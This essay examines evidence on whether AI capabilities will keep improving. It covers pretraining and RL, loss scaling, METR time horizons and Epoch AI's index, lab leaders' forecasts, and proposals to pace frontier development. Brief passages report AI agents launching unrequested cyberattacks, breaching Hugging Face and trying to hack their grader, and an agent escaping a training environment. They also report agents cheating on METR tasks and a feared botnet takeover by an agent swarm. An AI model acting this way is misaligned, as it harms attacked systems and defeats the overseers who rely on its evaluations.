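# Whether AI capabilities will keep improving: what frontier lab staff report, and the weaknesses in learning and reasoning that remain

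## How today's models are built and how their progress is measured

Nearly every leading AI system is built around a large language model, a neural network that predicts text. The companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. In a few years their models went from producing simple text to carrying out programming and research tasks that take a skilled person hours, and staff at the labs expect the improvement to continue. Yet the models learn little once training ends, need far more training text than any person reads in a lifetime, and make errors of judgement on long tasks. Whether progress will continue, and whether it will extend to those weaknesses, depends on which stages of building a model produce the gains. Understanding what the usual charts of progress measure also takes some care.

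### From text prediction to agent

A model begins as a network whose parameters, or weights, are random numbers. The weights determine how the network turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the lab runs a very large body of text through the network, split into tokens (short words or pieces of words). At each position, the network gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Over enough text, the weights come to encode rules of grammar and facts about Python without anyone writing them in, because they make the next token easier to predict. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes this process as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing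 the resulting intelligence.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and so may not do what a user asks. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes a task to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. The task takes a skilled person about 56 minutes. A base model may have seen thousands of such scripts, but it could easily continue the request with another request, or with a reply that never solves the problem, because that is how text on the internet often continues.

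Post-training deals with this, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the lab trains the model on worked examples of good answers, using much the same procedure as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes next, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For the data-conversion task, the grader can be a short program that runs the script on fresh files and compares the output with the right answer. Tasks that a program can check this way are called verifiable. No such program exists for judging an essay or a choice of research topic, so labs must rely on ratings from people or other models, which are slower or easier to fool. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*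 that RL teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

At this point the lab freezes the weights and releases the model. Two further sources of ability remain, and neither alters a single weight.

Models can use extra computation when they answer, often called inference compute. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. Each additional token requires another pass through the network, and each pass can draw on what earlier ones produced, so a hard question can receive far more computation than an easy one. These steps are useful because the model's earlier RL favoured chains of steps that ended in correct answers. The effects of RL and inference compute are therefore difficult to separate in the historical record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that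 heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

The other is the software around the model, known as a scaffold or harness, which gives the model tools, carries out the actions it chooses, and feeds back the results. With a harness, the model becomes an agent. In the data-conversion task, it can open the example files, write a script, run it, read the error message and try again. All of this passes through the context, the text available to the model as it works. The model's use of that text is called in-context learning. When the session ends, the context is lost and the weights are unchanged. A harness can save notes to a file and load them next time, but this is closer to keeping a diary than to acquiring a skill. The weights change only if the lab trains the model again, which it can do using records of these sessions.

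In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. This is a good first approximation but probably too neat, since Kaplan credits RL with teaching abilities as well as unlocking them. It does show why "the model got better" is ambiguous. A product can improve because a lab trained a stronger base model, because it ran more RL on the old one, or because someone rewrote the harness.

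### Loss, and what it costs to lower it

The oldest measure of progress looks at pretraining alone. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens predicted and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave the $i$-th correct one. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model, reading from the left, gives "really" a probability of 0.05, "like" 0.2 and "chocolate" 0.1 (the numbers are invented). The negative logs are 3.00, 1.61 and 2.30, and their average is 2.30. Raising $e$ to that power gives a perplexity of 10, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it were picking among ten equally likely tokens. A better model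 that gave "chocolate" 0.2 would lower the average to 2.07. A lower loss also means a smaller compressed file, because a good code can store a token of probability $p$ in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits.

A loss figure can be interpreted only in relation to the text it was measured on and the way that text was split into tokens. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured its published figures on a fixed set of material from its own codebase. Comparing those figures with another company's would be close to meaningless. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes this objection in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, along with the more basic one that a measure confined to pretraining misses at least half the picture.

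What makes loss attractive to researchers is its regularity. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted it with a formula that has since become standard:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

$L$ is the predicted loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be certain, for example, that the sentence will end in "chocolate" and not "coffee". The second term is the added loss from using a finite model, and the third is the added loss from using finite data. $A$ and $B$ scale these terms, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. Researchers estimate all five constants by training many smaller models and fitting the curve to their losses.

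Training compute grows roughly in proportion to $N \times D$, since each token has to pass through the network's parameters. If both exponents are one third, to keep the numbers round, making the model 8 times larger halves the second term, and using 8 times more data halves the third. Doing both halves the gap between the loss and $E$ and requires $8 \times 8 = 64$ times the compute.

As the loss approaches $E$, each equal reduction requires a larger multiple of compute. When $N$ and $D$ grow together, narrowing the gap between the loss and $E$ from 0.8 to 0.7 takes about 2.2 times the compute. Narrowing it to 0.6 multiplies compute by a further 2.5, to 0.5 by another 3.0, and to 0.4 by another 3.8. This is why frontier labs have enormous budgets, and why some people suspect that scaling must eventually run out of money.

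The formula holds only for a given set of methods and a given kind of data. Better methods change its constants, so that the same compute produces a lower loss. This is called algorithmic progress, whereas scaling means using more resources with broadly the same methods. The formula also doesn't show how a drop of 0.1 in loss affects what a model can do. A model with slightly lower loss might write noticeably better proofs or might only guess place names better. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) contrasts the long run of work on predictable scaling with the literature on specific abilities, which it calls less conclusive.

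### Scales built from test results

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure what a finished model can do. Once the leading models all score near 100% on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers then have to track progress on a harder test, whose scores share no common unit with the old ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to stitch the tests together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, borrows the method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

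$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

which comes to 50% when capability equals difficulty. The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models near its own level. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, where a model at 150 should score 59% on the shallow one (WeirdML) and 72% on the steep one (ARC-AGI). A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, and it can do so because many models have taken several of the same tests. It uses only the scores, with no information about a model's release date or computing budget. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, and Google DeepMind funded the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), although Epoch AI runs the index independently.

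The time horizon answers a different wish, for a unit that people can picture. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised it, and Kwa and colleagues describe the original construction. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that ranged from a one-second choice to projects of many hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of them and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Agents then tried every task about eight times. For each agent the researchers fitted the curve

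$$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ the human time for the task, $\beta$ the steepness of the decline and $\sigma$ the same S-shaped function that ECI uses. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. Asking for 80% success instead gave horizons four to six times shorter. METR has since enlarged the task suite, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), an update in November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

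A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. The agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

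Equal steps on either scale may not represent equal improvements. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distance between two ECI scores depends on modelling assumptions, much as it does with IQ. Fithian (2026) tested the time horizon scale directly in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitting the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on either chart is good evidence that models are improving, but weak evidence that they are improving at a constant rate.

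### Scores, usefulness and weaknesses

Arguments about the future of AI tend to treat three questions as one: whether scores will keep rising, whether models will become more useful in real work, and whether particular weaknesses will disappear. Someone can expect scores to keep rising and those weaknesses to remain without contradicting themselves.

Benchmark scores are the easiest measure of progress to forecast, because labs can target them. The acceleration that Epoch AI found was concentrated in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because answers are easy to check. Tasks with easily checked answers suit both benchmarks and training, so benchmark scores may improve faster than performance elsewhere.

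A model's usefulness also depends on things the tests don't measure. Most jobs require context that a newcomer lacks. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. A repair rated at nine hours from contractors' times might therefore take a maintainer between half an hour and just under two hours. Reliability matters too. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) observes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. It adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work automated, since the remaining failures tend to be harder to fix. Usefulness can also rise while scores stay the same, if the same model becomes cheaper or somebody builds a better harness for it.

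Particular weaknesses have to be checked one at a time, because the rising curve of overall progress does not show how each has changed. Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause for two models on that curve, GPT-4 and the later reasoning model o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failed runs, but only 2 of o1's 32. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, partly because o1 was failing on harder tasks.

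A given measure may also be unable to detect some weaknesses. Even if pretraining loss fell all the way to $E$, the released model's weights would still not change when a user corrected one of its mistakes.

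## What staff at the leading labs predict, and how far their word can be trusted

Staff at frontier labs use new models for weeks or months before the public does, and they see experiments that never turn into products, so their forecasts may reflect unpublished information. But many of them own shares in their employers. In 2026, senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expected models to keep improving. They differed in how definite their forecasts were and how much of their evidence outsiders could check.

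### Forecasts from 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, Pachocki told reporters to expect "pretty significant" improvements in the short term and "extremely significant" ones in the medium term, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. The newsletter Natural 20 (2026) quotes him more fully as saying on the same call that "the last two years have been surprisingly slow", though those years had produced the first reasoning models. He gave no date or measure for his forecast, so it is hard to say what would have proved it wrong. The Decoder suggests he was probably confident because GPT-5.5 could become the base for a new generation of reasoning models, as GPT-4o had for o1 and o3. If so, he had a stronger base model that could still improve with more reinforcement learning.

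Yann Dubois, who co-leads the OpenAI team that assembles the final stage of training, gave a less dramatic account soon after the launch. In the interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, he says that ability has grown steadily, but users feel a jump because usefulness depends on reliability. An agent has some chance of going wrong every few minutes, and the risk adds up over a long task. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 2% chance of ruining the job at each of 50 steps. It finishes correctly 36% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% raises that to 78%, which could make the agent reliable enough to work with. Dubois thinks OpenAI's models crossed this kind of threshold around December 2025. He bases this on his team's experience of trusting models with its work, and he expects their help with coding to keep speeding that work up. He also says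 that doubling the computation a model spends on an answer may bring only a small gain, and he regards continual learning, the ability to gain lasting skills after training, as a major unsolved problem.

By September, Pachocki had become more specific and more worried. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that an internal project called RLSlow first gave OpenAI's researchers confidence in mid-2023 that they could scale up the training of reasoning models. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his forecast in a commentary of the same title. Pachocki strongly expects, "based on internal results", that the current speed of progress could last into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive the development of their successors. He thinks the next few years are likely to bring jumps at least as large as those since 2023. The loss measurements he published in November showed outsiders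 one kind of internal result.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models now help to build the next ones. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, breaching Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded them. In his most specific forecast, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident is strong evidence that agents can cooperate on unauthorised attacks, but much weaker evidence of how quickly their abilities will grow. For that, he relies on the speed-up that he and others at the labs describe.

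Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less sure that the present approach is enough. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he put the chance of artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, at about 50% by the end of the decade. He thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs. The missing abilities he listed included learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. The probability is a personal judgement, but outsiders can check whether AI systems still lack these abilities.

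Staff who publicly break with their employers mostly do so because they think progress is too fast. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit the industry in September 2026. He estimates that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", according to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026). He worries about the consequences of AI but shows little caution in estimating its capabilities.

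The public seldom hears doubts about capabilities from lab staff willing to be named. Dubois says that almost every promising model at OpenAI prompts excitement, then doubt as people notice where it underperforms. In November 2024, such doubts became public through anonymous staff at several companies.

### The "wall" of November 2024

Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collected the reports as they appeared, starting with one from The Information. In May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he expected Orion, a model then in training, to be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Employees who later used or tested Orion said it was better, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One said it might not outperform earlier models at coding.

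Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another lab, then told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg confirmed the disappointment over Orion and also reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late.

Some experts thought the labs were running out of fresh, high-quality text, and that text written by models had not made up the shortage. Others suspected that language models alone could never reach superintelligence.

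Altman replied on X, "There is no wall." Amodei acknowledged to the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had "nothing but inductive inference" to suggest the next two years would be like the last ten, but said he had seen scaling succeed often enough to think it would probably continue. Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, had offered a more concrete reason for optimism a month earlier. In poker, he said, letting a program think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a far narrower problem than software, where the ratio could be very different.

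Releases over the next few months confirmed both the reporters' account of Orion and Altman's claim about progress. In December 2024, five weeks after Altman's post, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. It solved about 72% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, compared with 49% for o1. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By OpenAI's figures, it solved 38% of the same benchmark, more than GPT-4o's 31% but well below the 61% scored by o3-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI soon announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus and brought out a reasoning model instead.

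The more pessimistic readings treated pretraining as the only source of progress and overlooked RL and inference compute, which were about to supply most of the visible gains. Even for pretraining, the finding of "diminishing returns" was ambiguous, because the standard loss formula predicts them. A disappointing large model therefore need not mean that the trend has broken, and the figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show loss still falling.

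In May, Altman was too hopeful about Orion, although he ran the company that was training it. In November he was right that progress would continue, very probably because he knew how o3 was turning out. Inside knowledge seems to have been more useful once there were results than while a model was still being trained.

### Predictions that have come due

Amodei's guess about the next two years covered the period to November 2026, and it has held up well. Epoch AI, whose index does not rely on Anthropic's claims, found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived.

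He also told Fridman that the best models had climbed from 3 or 4% to about 50% on SWE-bench in ten months, and that they would probably reach 90% in another year. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 81% on the Verified version. That was roughly three quarters of the rise he had predicted, which is fairly close for an off-the-cuff estimate.

His forecast about programming did worse. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure was true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with, though the original forecast had sounded as if it covered code everywhere. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he later described models as "writing most of the code at major AI companies". That is still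 a smaller share than he forecast, and only at the companies where one would expect to see it first. He was right that AI would write more of the code, but his dates were too early for the wider industry. Amodei himself declared the forecast met, and only the labs hold full records of who or what wrote their code.

OpenAI's "research intern" raises the same problem, because the company both set the goal and judged whether it had been met. In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the intern goal met on 6 September, "according to our measurements". The company defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

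How impressive this is depends on how much direction the system needs. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) notes two caveats in OpenAI's own text. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Human interns need help too, so the claim is fair on a generous reading, but a sceptic could apply the same definition and reject it. The 2028 goal should be harder to meet through a generous definition alone. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and a system would have to do much of that to deserve to be called a researcher.

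Four forecasts are a small sample, and three of them came from the same chief executive. Still, the forecasters were more accurate about the direction of change than about dates, and more accurate about their own companies than about others.

A lab should be good at forecasting its own models because it chooses what to improve. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could probably make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it more, but gives priority to recursive self-improvement and automated safety research because they seem more urgent. Mowshowitz, who wishes the priorities were reversed, attributes this choice to competitive pressure. A lab's forecast about an ability therefore partly reflects where it plans to spend its compute. That makes the forecast more likely to come true for the chosen ability, but less useful as a guide to abilities that nobody at the lab is working on.

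### Motives and inside knowledge

The obvious reason to doubt lab staff's predictions is their financial interest in them. In November 2024, when Amodei said that scaling would probably continue, Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars. By September 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was boasting of a $30 trillion total addressable market, the revenue available if it could sell to every possible customer. Investors will believe a figure like that only if they expect models to become much more useful than they are now.

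Warnings of danger can serve the same interest, since saying that a product might take over the internet implies that it is powerful. They can also help with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the firms they turned down, so that those firms will copy the practice. This may well be good for safety, but it also means that Anthropic can benefit from a sober public statement, even if it also involves some sacrifice.

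Sceptics have interests too. Sutskever had just founded a small lab when he told Reuters that pretraining had plateaued. If scaling stops working, the company that spends the most no longer has the best chance of winning, which would suit a lab like his.

The predictions that reach the public also depend on who speaks and when. People who think language models are a dead end are less likely to join or stay at a company that builds them. Those who give interviews tend to be executives and team leaders speaking around a launch, and remarks made then are an unreliable guide to what the speaker believes over a year. Dubois says the mood inside OpenAI when it ships a model depends on where the company is in its cycle of excitement and doubt, and that the swings around GPT-5.5 were larger than usual.

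Still, insiders have known about some advances before the public did. The results that persuaded Pachocki in mid-2023 came more than a year before the public release of o1-preview, the first model from that line of work. An outside analyst who plotted only released models in early 2024 would have missed those results.

Some statements also go against the speaker's interests. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The Next Web points out that he published that statement three days after his company shipped GPT-6 Astra. A chief scientist who only wanted to please investors would probably not have written this. Similarly, Platformer suspected in 2024 that many people at Anthropic would be relieved if progress slowed, and would say so.

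Outsiders can't easily judge how large these sacrifices are. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but this is the company's own account. His September essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), so he may have been under some pressure to respond. Coxon made the clearest sacrifice by resigning.

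Even a statement against the speaker's own interests shows only that the speaker believes it. In July 2026, 1,134 people working at AI labs signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development, and it is unlikely that they were all protecting a share price. But colleagues see the same internal charts and talk to each other, so their signatures are far from being 1,134 independent observations. Insiders deserve a good deal of trust when they describe results they have already seen, less when they predict what those results will lead to in three years, and least when they predict how quickly the rest of the economy will change, since they have no special knowledge of it.

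### The choice to slow down

All these forecasts also rest on an assumption about policy. Pachocki states it explicitly, saying his forecast applies if AI development "continues along its current path". Several of the forecasters spent the second half of 2026 arguing that development should not continue along that path.

The idea had been developing at Anthropic for some months. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, had already written that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026).

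Amodei turned this into a plan in September. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can verify whether the lab keeps its promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. The last step is coordination with authoritarian states, to the extent that anyone can verify it. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that the lab has done so, rather than halting training.

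He thinks the same proposal made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying their safety would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

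By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was proposing a law that would require labs to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits that stop short of full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of the frontier as a whole. He still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning the race. His objection would hold even if Amodei's concern were entirely sincere.

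Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own version, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. It presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more able, and a lab must show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed the week before, and tying the first limit to people's ability to monitor the models. OpenAI does not say where that limit lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

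By its own account, OpenAI has already slowed down once. When an agent escaped from a training environment, the company stopped both training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, "at a real competitive cost". It argues that, without shared rules, cautious labs will fall behind.

An earlier episode at OpenAI gives some indication of how far a restriction of this kind would delay the progress that lab staff forecast. On 7 August, the company had to move its Astra model into more secure computing environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The Next Web reports that the rise made up for about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that total use across the workloads OpenAI analysed dropped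 by only about 2%. So a rule that covers a single model would probably delay progress much less than one that limits a lab's training as a whole.

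## What independent measurements of capability show

Labs choose which of their own results to publish, so outside measurements are a useful check on what lab staff predict. The two most cited come from METR and Epoch AI. In late 2026 both showed the leading models still improving quickly, though mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### METR's update of November 2026

By the spring of 2026, the best models were nearly too capable for METR's tests to measure. The suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026) had already suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

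METR responded with harder tasks that have checkable answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on these tasks, and estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

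These measurements depend on how long the tasks take people. The professionals METR pays to attempt them have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in 4 hours and another in 9 counts as a 6-hour task. When too few people succeed or nobody tries, METR uses an expert's estimate instead, and Fithian reports that it did so for 29% of the tasks in the previous suite.

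METR also checks for runs in which the agent got a passing score by cheating, and human reviewers correct those scores. A full evaluation takes at least a week or two, and METR doesn't evaluate every model. In mid-2026 it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a time horizon, so its chart omits some frontier models.

### Another year at the same rate

A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.33 doublings a year, which is a tenfold increase. Starting from 27 hours:

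$$27 \times 2^{12/3.6} \approx 27 \times 10 = 270 \text{ hours}$$

That is nearly seven 40-hour weeks. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and estimates of that have changed. METR's original estimate was 7 months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The models had not changed, but the new mix of tasks made two versions of GPT-4 look 35% and 57% weaker and GPT-5 look 55% stronger, which steepened the line between them.

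| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in a year | Horizon a year after 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original estimate | 3.3 times | about 90 hours |
| 4.2 months | 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 | 7.2 times | about 200 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's estimate of November 2026 | 10 times | about 270 hours |
| 89 days | METR's estimate of January 2026, for the period since 2024 | 17 times | about 460 hours |

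The 4.2-month row is a rough calculation from two points on different sets of tasks, so METR's fitted trend deserves more weight. The new figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, nearly what the oldest suite gave for the period since 2024. The update is therefore better evidence that progress has stayed fast than that it has sped up again.

For the horizon to reach 270 hours, the labs would have to, among other things, keep adding whatever has been producing the gains. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable part of compute spending. A lab can quickly multiply its spending on a small budget item, but spending on a large one can't grow much faster than the whole budget. METR's November estimate shows no such slowdown, though the forecast has another year to run.

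The chart also can't give much warning of a slowdown, because the first half of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. METR fits an exponential partly because the data show no sign of growth levelling off, but it found that with only the first half of an S-curve, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Difficulty for AI would also have to keep rising with task length in the same way as it does across the existing tasks, and Fithian sees no reason to assume in advance that it will. If difficulty hardly rises between 30 hours and 300, a modest improvement in a model could raise its horizon sharply. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall even as models keep improving. METR's measurements could therefore overstate or understate progress, even with perfect data.

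Somebody would also have to build the tasks and time people doing them. About four people attempted each task in the earlier suite. At that rate, one 270-hour task would take 1,080 hours of skilled work, more than half a working year, and some attempts would fail.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used this trend to guess that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, probably between 15 and 40. The record then was about 5 hours. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in March *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) said the forecast already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess. It was measured on different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a good reason not to revise a forecast after one surprising model.

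### Epoch AI's index and the test for acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra later reached 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

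At 14 points a year, the June record would have reached about 168 by the time Fable 5.2 came out. The actual rise was about twice as large, a surplus of 6 points. That could be the start of a faster trend, but it could easily be a temporary burst. The record rose by nearly 5 points in the two months to December 2025, after rising by less than 3 in the previous four, and the longer trend stayed close to a straight line. The surplus is also about as wide as the 90% interval on a single score. Fable 5's interval, for example, ran from 159.3 to 165.8. Scores can change between versions of the dataset too. Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 in an Epoch AI dataset from around the start of 2026 and 153.1 in a later one.

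A flexible enough curve will fit any past data, so a chart can easily seem to show an acceleration after the fact. In April 2026 Epoch AI therefore tested curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It used four metrics: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. The logarithm makes a time horizon that doubles at a constant rate appear as a straight line.

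The researchers tried eight curves for each metric. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. The others fell between these two: a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and four curves that steepen at different rates.

For ECI, they fitted all eight curves to scores up to June 2024 and measured how far each one missed the later results. They repeated this after adding each later observation, and judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each cutoff. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and the broad conclusions held in all four.

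Progress had sped up on three of the metrics (ECI, time horizons and mathematics). Across these, separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 on ECI, when the best non-reasoning model had 135.2. Two months later GPT-4.5, the non-reasoning model that had disappointed OpenAI's staff, scored 137.6.

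The study is strong evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show whether progress is still accelerating. On each metric, several other steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. If the two lines are right, reasoning models brought a one-time increase in pace, and progress should now be fast but steady. If one of the other curves is right, the pace is still increasing. These forecasts are nearly the same over six months but differ enormously after a few years.

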